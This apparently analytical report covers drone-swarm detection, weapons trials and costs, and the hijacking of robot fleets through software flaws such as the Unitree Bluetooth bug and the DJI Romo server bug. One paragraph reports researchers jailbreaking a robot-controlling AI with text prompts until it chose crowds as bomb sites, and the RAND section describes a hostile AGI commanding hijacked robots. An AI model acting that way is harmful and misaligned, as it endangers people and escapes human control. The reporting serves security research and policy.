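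Keeping count is difficult even when the radar detects every drone. Each sweep produces a new set of dots, and software has to match each dot to a drone. With three drones there are 6 ways to match the old dots to the new ones, and with ten there are 3,628,800. The software can rule out most of these because a drone can only fly so far between sweeps. When paths cross, though, it may swap two drones, merge them or count one twice. Such errors could explain part of the disagreement about Barksdale. Even with a correct count, the guards there would not have known whether the drones were a swarm.

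How easily a defender can detect a swarm by radio depends on how its drones coordinate. The drones in the Chinese bamboo forest broadcast their planned paths to one another, and a swarm like that gives a receiver more signals to detect than a single pre-programmed drone does. Choi's drones follow their neighbours by lidar and send nothing to one another, so a defender would have to rely on radar, cameras and microphones to detect them.

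### Why most alerts would be false

Even a very good detection system will mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 100,000 lawful drone flights pass near a city's protected sites in a year, along with 10 hostile ones. The system raises an alert for 95% of the hostile flights and, by mistake, for 1% of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented, but they are generous to the system. The share of alerts that are real is

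(10 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.95 + 100,000 × 0.01) = 9.5 ÷ 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

Guards would get nearly three alerts a day, but only about one every five or six weeks would be real. After a month of chasing hobbyists, many would respond more slowly to the next alert, even if it was real.

The table shows what happens when one or more of the assumptions change.

| Assumptions | Real alerts a year | False alerts a year | Share that are real |
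|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| System detects every hostile flight | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Remote ID clears 90% of lawful flights first | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Remote ID and the lower false-alarm rate together | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Ruling out innocent flights raises the share of flagged flights that are hostile far more than detecting the last few hostile ones does. This is the best argument for Remote ID, provided that hostile drones do not also broadcast a valid identity.

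A defender could also raise the alarm only for three or more drones moving together. Few hobbyists fly that way, so a coordinated attack might stand out. But flocks of birds and drone light shows would still set off alerts, and the system would ignore a lone drone like the one that hit Port Shuaiba.

The problem is easier at military bases than in cities, because hardly anyone is allowed to fly there. DefenseScoop reports that Guillot told senators of 350 detections at about 100 American installations in 2024, an average of three to four per installation, which is few enough for guards to investigate every one. The total is an imperfect count of the drones, since bases without good sensors miss some. In March 2026 Guillot reported an increase and said better equipment might explain part of it, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*. He also said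 the military was now defeating about a quarter of the drones it detected, compared with almost none a year earlier.

### What wider monitoring would cost

The cheapest improvement is probably for agencies to share the data they already have. In February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Funk and Toropin (2026), in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*, call it a case of mistaken identity. A common air picture, a single live map that combines civil and military sensor data with the positions of known aircraft, might well have prevented it. Guillot has asked for links that let machines exchange such data directly. The Air Force also wants to field software from the company Base Operations that analyses drone incursions, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to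 operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*.

The need for secrecy makes it hard for agencies to share a map of everything the sensors detect. The map would also show where the sensors detect nothing, and a leak becomes more likely as more agencies see it. Northern Command will not name the base where it used its mobile counter-drone kit. GAO had to leave sensitive material out of the public version of its report on drones near airports, including some of the basis for its conclusions.

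The same map also raises a privacy objection, because it would record where journalists, protesters and hobbyists fly and, through Remote ID, where they stand. Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot, argued in court that Remote ID amounts to surveillance without a warrant. An American appeals court rejected his challenge to the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson* in 2022, but left room for later complaints about how the authorities use the data. Deleting the tracks of harmless flights after a few days would meet much of the objection, though investigators would lose records they might want if a pattern emerged months later.

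Putting sensors at every critical site costs far more. The reported deployment of Aegis, a Taiwanese system, does not show that Taiwan has done this. OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Countermeasure Systems Developed and Deployed in Taiwan*, another summary written by software, describes Aegis as deployed at over 1,200 critical sites. Army Recognition's *Taiwan develops Aegis counter drone system to protect air bases* explains that these are sites worldwide where the manufacturer, Cub Elecparts, has installed it.

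Taiwan's actual purchases give a better idea of the price. Lo and Hetherington report in *Drone countermeasure system to be ready this year* that the army's contract with Tron costs US$30.1 million. If this is the order for 26 systems that Wu describes, each costs nearly $1.2 million. In *Taiwan unveils four-step strategy to strengthen anti-drone defenses*, Huang and Wang describe a larger plan to buy more than 600 systems for about $529 million, or at most about $880,000 each. At that price, equipping 1,200 sites would cost about $1.06 billion, which may not include the staff to monitor the systems. Cub Elecparts used to make tyre-pressure sensors and car radar, and its system adapts car radar bands, so mass-produced parts may lower the cost. New drones can also make an expensive sensor obsolete, as Taiwan's trouble with frequency bands illustrates.

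Cameras and microphones at 1,200 sites would also record people who have nothing to do with drones. Radar is less intrusive because it cannot capture faces or conversations.

Watching for unusual drone purchases could give the longest warning, but buyers in the United States have not had to prove who they are. Justice Department testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) quotes the FBI director's 2016 warning that easy retail sales and the "lack of verified identification requirement" would lead to an attack. It lists several plots the department disrupted and says one of the first federal prosecutions, in 2012, involved a plan to fly an armed drone into the US Capitol.

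A purchase register would have the same false-alarm problem as the sensors. Farmers, film crews and light-show companies all buy drones in quantity, while a small plot needs only a small order, so nearly every flagged buyer would be innocent. The authorities would also hold a list of people who had done nothing except buy drones. Shops could limit the intrusion by keeping the records themselves and releasing them only with a warrant, but then nobody would notice a suspicious order until there was some other reason to look.

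Police already watch for explosives, which are a better target for monitoring because far fewer people buy them. In September 2026, British police arrested five men near RAF Fairford, a base that American bombers were using, on suspicion of explosives offences and of preparing a terrorist act. Tracking explosives would not help against drones that carry only cameras, as the ones over Langley may have.

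## Trials of weapons meant to stop many drones at once

Saturation can defeat even a defence that detects and identifies every drone. Suppose that the defence detects the drones at distance R, that they fly at speed v, and that each engagement takes t seconds on one of c weapons. Before they arrive, the defence can stop about

c × R ÷ (v × t)

drones. R ÷ v is the time the drones take to reach the target, and each weapon can complete one engagement every t seconds.

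A weapon that needs 10 seconds per drone can stop 10 drones if it first detects them 2 kilometres away and they fly at 20 metres per second, because they take 100 seconds to arrive. If 30 drones attack together, 20 get through. If someone launches the same 30 from a truck 500 metres away, they arrive in 25 seconds, which gives the weapon time to stop two and start on a third. The defender would need 15 of these weapons to stop all 30.

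| Change to the example | Time available | Drones stopped | Drones that get through, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 s | 10 | 20 |
| Three weapons instead of one | 100 s | 30 | 0 |
| Half the shots miss | 100 s | 5 | 25 |
| Drones fly at 40 m/s | 50 s | 5 | 25 |
| Guards take 60 s to identify the drones and decide | 40 s | 4 | 26 |
| Launch from 500 metres | 25 s | 2 | 28 |

The formula overestimates the defence by assuming that its weapons reach as far as its sensors and never run out of ammunition. It also underestimates how well the defence can handle a spread-out attack. If the 30 drones arrived one every 10 seconds, a single weapon could stop them all. Coordination therefore helps an attacker even if the drones use it only to arrive at the same time.

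A defender can buy more weapons, look for faster ones, or look for a weapon that stops several drones in one engagement. Three trials in 2024 and 2025 tested some of these options.

### The 2024 demonstration at Yuma

In June 2024, the Pentagon's counter-drone office spent four weeks at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona sending groups of drones against nine prototype defences. Eight companies had built the prototypes, which the office chose from 58 proposals. The Army's own account, *Joint Counter-Small UAS Office conducts successful counter drone-swarm demonstration* (Lacdan, 2024), reports more than 40 drones in each session, while Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* gives a maximum of 50. The drones included jets, slower propeller aircraft and small helicopters, and weighed from under 20 pounds (9 kilograms) to over 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms). They converged on one target from different directions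 and at different heights and speeds, and the office had not told the companies what to expect.

The defenders used guided rockets, machine guns, interceptor drones and jammers. Software mattered as much as firepower, because it had to assign weapons to drones. If two weapons fire at the same drone, one engagement is wasted, and in the example above every wasted engagement lets another drone through. Colonel Michael Parent, in charge of acquisitions at the office, said that no single method could defeat an attack like this and that a defence needs several layers.

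The office withheld the scores, so that conclusion is the most useful result it has published. Janes reported that all eight companies had proved they could track and engage several drones at once, but "several" is far fewer than 40. An outsider cannot tell whether the best system stopped nearly all the drones in a session or only a few.

It is also uncertain how much the attacking drones behaved like a swarm. The office's call for proposals defined a swarm by its "coordinated behavior", according to *Pentagon’s counter-drone office to demo swarm destruction in 2024* (Judson, 2023). But accounts of the trial describe waves of different types of aircraft, and mention no drones that dodged, carried shielding or reorganised after losses. The main event included no laser or microwave weapons, although the office tested a microwave weapon in a side event. The office left heavy electronic interference,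 which is normal in Ukraine, for its next demonstration.

### Two trials of microwave weapons

A high-power microwave weapon disrupts or damages a drone's electronics with intense radio energy. Its beam is wide enough to disable several drones at once. If each engagement stops k drones, the defence can stop k times as many as the formula gives.

The British Army tested a radio-wave weapon built by a consortium led by the defence company Thales UK at Manorbier, a firing range in West Wales, and announced the results in April 2025. Soldiers from 106 Regiment Royal Artillery brought down two swarms in a single engagement, and more than 100 drones across all the trials, according to *British Army uses radio waves to down drone swarms*, a statement from DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment agency. The statement does not give the size of either swarm, so each may have had only a handful of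 drones. It also does not mention coordination, evasive flying or shielding.

The weapon's range is up to 1 kilometre. Sergeant Mayers, the first soldier to bring down drones with it, said it would be a great asset if it had more range and power. The beam weakens with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power, or a narrower beam that covers fewer drones.

The weapon's manufacturer staged the trial that brought down the most drones. On 26 August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas microwave weapon at Camp Atterbury in Indiana and reported that it disabled all 61 drones flown (Epirus, 2025). Four small scenarios used 12 of the drones. In one, two groups of three approached from opposite directions, and the weapon disabled the first group before turning to the second. In another, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close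 together, and the weapon disabled it without affecting the other. In the finale, one pulse brought down the remaining 49 drones at once. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), by the only journalist present, confirms that 49 quadcopters fell together.

This is good evidence that one shot can stop many drones, but the conditions favoured the weapon. Epirus invited the audience and arranged the flights to be easy to watch. A single pulse disabled all 49 drones, so they must all have been inside the beam at once. The company did not give the distance or mention any drones that tried to escape or carried shielding. Military electronics often have some protection against stray radio energy, so a result against quadcopters may not hold for military drones. Nobody tested the weapon against dozens of drones coming from all sides, as they could in a swarm attack. The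 Yuma trial had attempted such a test with other weapons.

If a weapon had the British system's range of 1 kilometre, drones flying at 20 metres per second would be exposed to it for 50 seconds. If it needed 10 seconds to turn and fire, it would have time for five pulses. It could stop 30 drones that came in five groups of six, but only five drones if each came from a different direction. The weapon can therefore be saturated too, though this depends more on the number of separate groups than on the number of drones.

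The evidence from a later test relies less on the manufacturer's own claims. Scoles reports in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* that operators fired an Army prototype based on Leonidas at 12 drones at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in June 2026, while the Defense Secretary watched, and all 12 fell. This was also a demonstration for a visitor, and it used a quarter as many drones as the Indiana test.

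### How the other weapons stop a drone

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the pilot's commands or the satellite signals a drone navigates by. It can affect many drones at once and leaves them intact. Jamming is less effective against saturation attacks by drones that use terminal guidance, fibre-optic cables or camera navigation, because they depend less on those signals. It could still disrupt a swarm whose members share their flight paths by radio, but each drone might carry on alone.

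This weakness is growing. Brigadier General Matthew Ross directs Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which has coordinated American counter-drone work since August 2025. In *A View from CT Foxhole* (Morrow and Rassler, 2026), he said the biggest changes in drones over five years were their ability to operate in contested environments and their use in large numbers. Microwaves avoid this weakness because they attack the drone's own electronics. Defence Industry Europe's *Epirus Leonidas destroys 49 drones in largest swarm test at Camp Atterbury* notes that they also work on autonomous and fibre-optic drones.

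A laser heats one spot on a drone until a part fails, such as a control surface, a motor or the electronics. A beam of 20 to 50 kilowatts can do this to a small drone within seconds, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *laser focusing defense capabilities*. Scientific American explains that lasers generally reach farther than microwaves but engage only one drone at a time. If burning through a drone takes three seconds and aiming at the next takes two, a laser stops 20 drones in the first example and five when the launch is 500 metres away. This is twice the rate of the 10-second weapon, but still too slow to stop 30 drones in either case.

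The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* warns that rain, fog, smoke and other obscurants can shorten a laser beam's range and reduce its quality. A weaker beam needs longer on each drone, so a laser can stop fewer drones in fog, even when they are within range. The laser must also stay on one small spot of a drone that may be moving quickly across its view, and engineers have had to toughen its delicate optics for use on vehicles.

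Guns are simpler and work in poor weather, but they need good aim. In June 2026, the US Army successfully tested software that helps vehicle-mounted weapons hit drones while both are moving (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*). In November, *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Army had also tested ordinary shotguns as a control group for newer technology. Many weapons demonstrations lack this comparison, which is useful because a costly system that does no better than a shotgun is not worth buying. But a shotgun works only over tens of metres. A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses the last 50 metres in two and a half seconds, so a soldier may have time for only one or two shots.

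Guided missiles reach much farther and rarely need a second attempt, but an eight-missile launcher can stop at most eight drones before reloading. Major General Sean Gainey, then head of the counter-drone office, said in 2023 that against a large attack "you won't have enough interceptors". He wanted jamming and microwaves to stop some of the drones and 30-millimetre guns to stop others.

An interceptor drone chases another drone and rams it, catches it in a net or explodes beside it. One interceptor usually stops one attacker, but many can fly at the same time, so c in the formula can be 20 or 30 for much less money than 20 or 30 lasers would cost. Launching and directing them all within a minute or two is difficult, and the attacker faces much the same coordination problem. Swarmer, the company behind Ukraine's small drone groups, is now leading work on an autonomous interception system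 with three partners, according to OECD's *Swarmer and Partners Develop AI-Driven Drone Interceptor System for Defense*. Interceptors also have very little time to catch drones launched nearby, and against drones launched from 500 metres away they would have to be in the air already.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Armies most often quote figures that compare the cost of missiles with the cost of electricity. A Patriot PAC-3 interceptor can cost more than $3 million, and an Iranian Shahed drone often costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to Laser Wars' *The Pentagon Wants to Field Laser Weapons at Scale Within 3 Years*. At these prices, the defender spends 60 to 150 times as much as the attacker on each exchange, even if every missile hits. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* makes the same argument, citing a $2 million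 missile.

The British microwave weapon costs an estimated 10 pence per shot, according to Ruitenberg's *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm* (2025). An earlier DE&S statement, *British Army test radiofrequency weapon on drones for the first time*, shows that this is the cost of energy. The figure excludes the crew, repairs and the weapon itself, and Britain had already spent more than £40 million on research and development. Lasers also use little more than electricity per shot.

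Ross is sceptical of relying on such arithmetic alone. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he gave reporters the example of a system that costs $6 million to buy. At that price, a weapon that stops 35 drones a day at the front costs less than $500 per drone after a year, about the price of a cheap attack drone. At an American base with the 2024 average of 3.5 detections a year, a weapon that stopped every drone for ten years would cost about $171,000 per drone, not counting repairs or wages.

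Cost per shot matters most in a long war, because a defender who spends millions shooting down each cheap drone will eventually run out of missiles or money. It matters less when a government is preparing for one attack on a city. A $3 million missile is worth firing if it saves a full stadium. The harder problem is having enough weapons in the right place. Putting one $6 million weapon at each of 1,200 critical sites would cost $7.2 billion, nearly seven times the earlier estimate for sensors, and each weapon would protect only the area within its range.

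### Why a city or an airport is harder to defend

Soldiers at the front accept weapons that scatter shrapnel and block radio signals because the drone attacks would be worse and few civilians are nearby. In a city, falling drones can hit people below, and so can bullets and missiles that miss. Lasers and microwaves avoid the danger from missed shots and leave no unexploded ammunition of their own, which is a large part of their appeal near populated areas.

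A disabled drone still falls. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that drops from 100 metres hits the ground at 44 metres per second, or about 160 kilometres an hour, and an armed one may still carry intact explosives. Andy Lowery, the chief executive of Epirus, told Axios that stadiums, ports and airports will need Leonidas. Epirus has shown that it can drop a single drone into a chosen safe zone, but it would be far harder to control where 49 drones landed if they fell together over a stadium. The safest place to stop them is outside the city, before they reach the crowd, but this is impossible if they are launched from inside the city.

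Radio-based weapons create other risks. Jamming satellite navigation can mislead airliners as well as drones, and jamming other frequencies may cut off the phones and radios that rescuers need. A microwave pulse strong enough to disable a drone might also affect electronics behind the drone. Epirus's test with two neighbouring drones suggests that operators can limit the effect, but it is weak evidence that firing beside a hospital or a taxiing aircraft would be safe.

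Near an airport, a laser beam that misses a drone continues past it and could dazzle a pilot. In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection fired a laser called LOCUST near El Paso, Texas, at what officials took for a threatening drone. Scoles reports that the object may have been a party balloon. Nobody had coordinated the shot with the FAA, which closed the airspace around El Paso's international airport. If the object was a balloon, an attacker could have caused the same closure without a swarm.

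The Pentagon and the FAA then tested LOCUST together in March. *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026), a Pentagon release reproduced by Newsroom America, reports that the FAA found the laser posed minimal risk to air traffic. This removes one obstacle to using LOCUST, provided that its operators talk to air traffic controllers first. Jammers, guns and falling drones are still dangerous near a runway. Danish officials chose not to shoot at drones over Copenhagen Airport because of similar safety concerns.

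Even a military base cannot use weapons in its own airspace as freely as on a battlefield. In *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push* (Vincent, 2026), Ross says he wants to use lasers and microwaves "in a way that doesn’t impede the critical functions of that base". He says that tests have proved the science and that the military now has to learn to use these weapons in practice.

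Cities also make saturation worse. Buildings block radar and sight lines, which reduces R, and identifying a drone takes longer where many lawful ones fly. Each weapon that is too dangerous to fire reduces c. Three weapons that would stop all 30 drones over open ground could therefore stop very few of them in a city, even if it were clear who had the legal authority to fire.

### American programmes at the end of 2026

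In October 2026, the task force named four weapons for a year-long pilot at American bases. Leonidas is a microwave weapon, and the other three are lasers from AeroVironment, Kord and Boeing. Service members will run and maintain the weapons. Scanlon reports that the Pentagon has not said which weapon will go to which base or how many there will be. The pilot should give more realistic information about breakdowns, staffing and cost than a two-hour demonstration. Because so few drones appear at these bases, it may not show much about how the weapons handle many at once.

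GAO has found that moving from successful prototypes to weapons in regular use has been difficult. The Air Force's THOR, a trailer-sized microwave weapon, is an example. In a 2023 test it was "exceptionally effective" against a drone swarm, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Leader Calls for Counter-Drone, Airborne Directed Energy Weapons*. The Air Force announced a successor but has announced no tests since. Its budget request for 2027 includes $91.8 million for research and testing of such weapons, but the procurement part doesn't mention them.

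The Army has committed to a joint laser weapon programme by 2028, according to Lawrence (2026) in *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028*. In October 2026, BAE Systems unveiled two products for use against mass drone attacks and missiles, as Singsit (2026) reported in *BAE Systems unveils MDACS and HPM to counter drone swarms*.

Military officials are more cautious than the manufacturers. Michael Dodd, the Pentagon official in charge of critical technologies, wrote in August 2026 that the armed forces should fire these weapons far more often, with the units that will use them, because testing "can't be a once-a-year event on a range". He also wants equipment that can track and defeat many threats at the same time, which suggests he does not think the military has enough of it yet. Ross said the same month that he did not feel the problem was solved, according to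 DefenseScoop's *One year in, America's counter-drone task force*. When he announced the pilot's weapons in October, he said there was "no silver bullet".

The next trial should begin by mid-December at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Invites Seven Industry Teams to Directed Energy Shoot-Off at Dugway* (2026) lists the seven entrants, one of which mounts its weapon on a drone. They will fire at drones above and below the horizon, and Ross wants those that perform well to receive purchase orders immediately. All seven weapons are lasers, so each will have to stop a swarm one drone at a time.

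## Robot fleets taken over through software flaws

In a fleet takeover, an intruder exploits a shared flaw to control robots that are already in homes and workplaces, so counter-drone weapons are of little use. Researchers disclosed one such flaw in walking robots in September 2025 and another in the servers behind a robot vacuum cleaner in February 2026. There is no public evidence that anyone has used either flaw in an attack.

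### The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots

The Chinese company Unitree makes four-legged and humanoid robots that are cheap enough for laboratories and police forces to try out. On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

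Owners set up these robots by sending them Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth, and Unitree made two mistakes in this step. Every robot used the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who learned the keys could get into all of them. The robots also did not check that they had received a network name and password, so an intruder could send a command instead and gain complete control of the robot's computer. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, four models had the flaw because they share firmware, the software built into a device.

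The researchers called the flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. Their published proof of concept only made a robot reboot. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026), a report from a security company, describes a later demonstration in Shanghai in which an attack on one robot spread to others nearby. In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a new Bluetooth attack on a version of the G1. He tested its spread on two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Robots can therefore infect one another, but nobody has shown this happening across a large fleet.

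How far an infection would spread depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one can reach. If each infects two others on average, one infected robot becomes more than 2,000 after ten rounds, as long as enough robots are within range. If each infects only half a robot on average, the expected total is two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). An infection would spread easily through a warehouse full of identical robots, but not from a robot that is the only one in a police station. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* says that differences in firmware, separate networks and quick repairs would also slow the spread, and that a real outbreak is unlikely.

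Unitree handled the 2025 disclosure badly. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May, and it stopped answering them in July. Nine days after they went public, it said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. It did better the following year, when Laflamme found that its cloud service gave any customer a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree fixed this in July 2026, before he published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that new firmware followed on 1 September and that Laflamme received $6,700 in rewards, though he has not checked whether the firmware works.

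### The DJI login that opened 7,000 vacuum cleaners

Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and build a remote-control app. When he connected the app in early 2026, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded, according to The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, points out that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws.

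Authentication establishes who a user is, while authorisation establishes what that user may do. DJI's servers correctly authenticated Azdoufal as a customer but did not limit him to his own robot. The service carrying messages between the robots and DJI had no rules about which customer could read which robot's messages (DroneXL, 2026). DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection, but this did not stop Azdoufal, because encryption protects data from outsiders while it travels to the server, and he had logged in as a customer.

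On 10 February he demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes his laptop listed 6,700 robots in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Using only the serial number of a vacuum that another journalist was reviewing, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room with 80% battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. He could not drive that robot or look through its camera, because DJI had already blocked this. He said he had tested the remote control and video earlier with a friend. Headlines such as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* therefore overstate what he demonstrated, because he did not show that he could drive all the robots whose data he could read.

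DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. It released a patch on 8 February that did not reach all of its servers until the 10th. Half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge that it had already fixed the problem. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI had told The Verge that nearly all the suspicious activity came from researchers, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". Wilmot's *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (2026) reports that DJI gave its newer vacuums an offline mode in October.

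The OECD monitor's entry, *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach*, lists the case as an AI incident because it violated people's privacy. The privacy problem was real, but it came from a missing permission check on a server, so it provides little evidence about the safety of the vacuums' AI.

The American company SharkNinja had a similar flaw in a much larger fleet. In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that about 674,000 devices in one server region responded to a probe, a hundred times as many as Azdoufal listed. The researcher took control of only one other vacuum, which he had bought himself. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July.

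### Access to many robots is not a swarm

Even with full control of every Romo, Azdoufal would not have had a swarm. Each vacuum was confined to a different home and had no information about the others. To turn them into a swarm, an intruder would have needed a task that robots in 7,000 separate homes could share, and software to assign each robot its part.

The vacuums also could not have hurt many people. A 4-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy, less than an apple falling off a table. The realistic danger is spying and harassment. In 2024 hackers took over vacuums made by Ecovacs, another Chinese company, and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse.

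Heavier robots could do more harm. A 35-kilogram humanoid walking at 2 metres per second has 70 joules of kinetic energy, nearly 400 times as much as the vacuum. It also has arms, but Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum, doubts that today's humanoids will ever learn to be dexterous. If he is right, a hijacked humanoid would be poor at handling tools or weapons, but it could still knock someone down the stairs.

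A takeover would also be more dangerous if many of the robots worked in one building, because they could reach the same people and block the same exits. The intruder would still have to direct them, perhaps with a language model like those in the drone simulations described earlier.

The safeguards built into such models may not stop an intruder. In *AI robots can go rogue* (2026), the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez describes how he and his colleagues got past these safeguards using only text prompts. In one trial, the AI controlling a robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for a bomb.

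Some machines could do serious damage without any coordination. With a single command, an intruder could stop thousands of self-driving cars at once, and the cars would block roads and hold up ambulances wherever they were.

### RAND's warning about robots and advanced AI

RAND, an American research organisation, published *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* in the same month as the Unitree disclosure. In it, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a person using one. Their definition of a robot includes self-driving cars, drones and household machines, which together far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff.

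The paper points out that a robot is a computer that can act physically, so anyone who hacks it can act physically through it. Many robots share software, so one flaw may expose a whole fleet to attack. The last step of the argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An AGI might find the flaws and then direct each robot intelligently, providing the coordination that Azdoufal lacked. The paper acknowledges that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

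The table below condenses the paper's list of threats.

| Who is behind it | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare using all three |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty attacks |
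| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty attack | None listed |

These entries rank possible harm, not its likelihood. The most striking is the mass-casualty attack by an individual, which resembles Russell's fear that autonomy would let attackers act without accomplices.

Vermeer and colleagues' worst case is an imagined attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container capacity. The Unitree and DJI cases support the premise that one flaw can give an attacker access to many robots, but they are very weak evidence for this scenario. The attacker would need to control several makers' machines at once, and somebody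 or something would have to obtain and load the explosives.

A software update cannot add hands to a robot vacuum, and the paper's greatest concern is robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI. The requirement for onboard computing power may be too narrow, since a robot can also be controlled from a distant server, as DJI's vacuums were. Cutting the network connection would block new commands from a server but would not stop a robot that runs the AI on board.

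### The risk-management pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid, with safe design at the base. A robot should withstand damage and programming errors, and if it can no longer work, it should move somewhere harmless, such as the side of the road. People should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation.

The middle level is physical and digital security. Makers should prevent anyone from tampering with a robot's safety features, adding dangerous equipment or breaking into its software. The Unitree and DJI flaws were failures at this level, and both involved well-known kinds of mistake that ordinary good practice could have prevented.

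The top level consists of laws and incentives: liability for makers and sellers, safety and security standards, rules on use, and bans on the most dangerous combinations of features. The paper's examples include bans on weapons for civilian robots and on AGI in robot controllers. It also suggests requiring robots to install updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, which would stop an intruder from reprogramming them as they moved around.

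The paper suggests that robots carry receivers that let authorised people steer them away from hazards or shut them down. But if every robot had the same receiver, a flaw in it would expose far more machines than the flaw in Unitree's robots did.

Vermeer and colleagues admit that most, if not all, broad restrictions on robots would harm economic competitiveness. The strength, mobility and dexterity that make a robot useful also make it dangerous. Bans are also hard to enforce, because a maker can follow the wording while defeating the purpose, and inspectors cannot examine millions of machines. They therefore want rules to depend on the setting. Robot vacuum cleaners would be allowed in most homes and offices but banned from the Oval Office, and makers would have to justify each capability beyond what the job requires. Makers of humanoids would find that requirement hard to accept, since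 they market each robot as able to do many jobs.

### Dependence on Chinese robot makers

Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and Vermeer and colleagues fear that American dependence on them would give China opportunities for spying and sabotage. A manufacturer can command its robots without exploiting a security flaw, because it writes their updates and often runs their servers.

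Some evidence supports the fear of spying. Recorded Future reports that researchers found a Unitree G1 sending sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's knowledge. In 2025, researchers found an undocumented way to access an older Unitree robot dog remotely. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he could not tell whether Unitree introduced such weaknesses deliberately or carelessly. None of these findings shows a Chinese maker ordering its robots to cause physical harm.

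The Shark flaw shows that buying American does not rule out careless security. South Korean agencies that tested robot vacuums in 2025 found flaws in several Chinese models, but a Chinese Roborock did fine, as did vacuums from the Korean companies Samsung and LG.

The United States has nevertheless restricted robots by where they are made. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them there, added foreign-made mobile robots to its list of security risks. New models generally cannot get approval unless the Department of War grants an exemption (FCC, 2026). The rule names no country, but *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it is widely understood to target China. The rule also covers robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates'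 *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

Owners can keep their robots and shops can keep selling models that already have approval, although news reports called the rule a ban. The rule may limit future dependence on foreign robots without making the present fleet safer. Existing robots can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If that permission ended while people were still using the robots, the rule would leave known flaws unfixed.

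### Defences for a whole fleet

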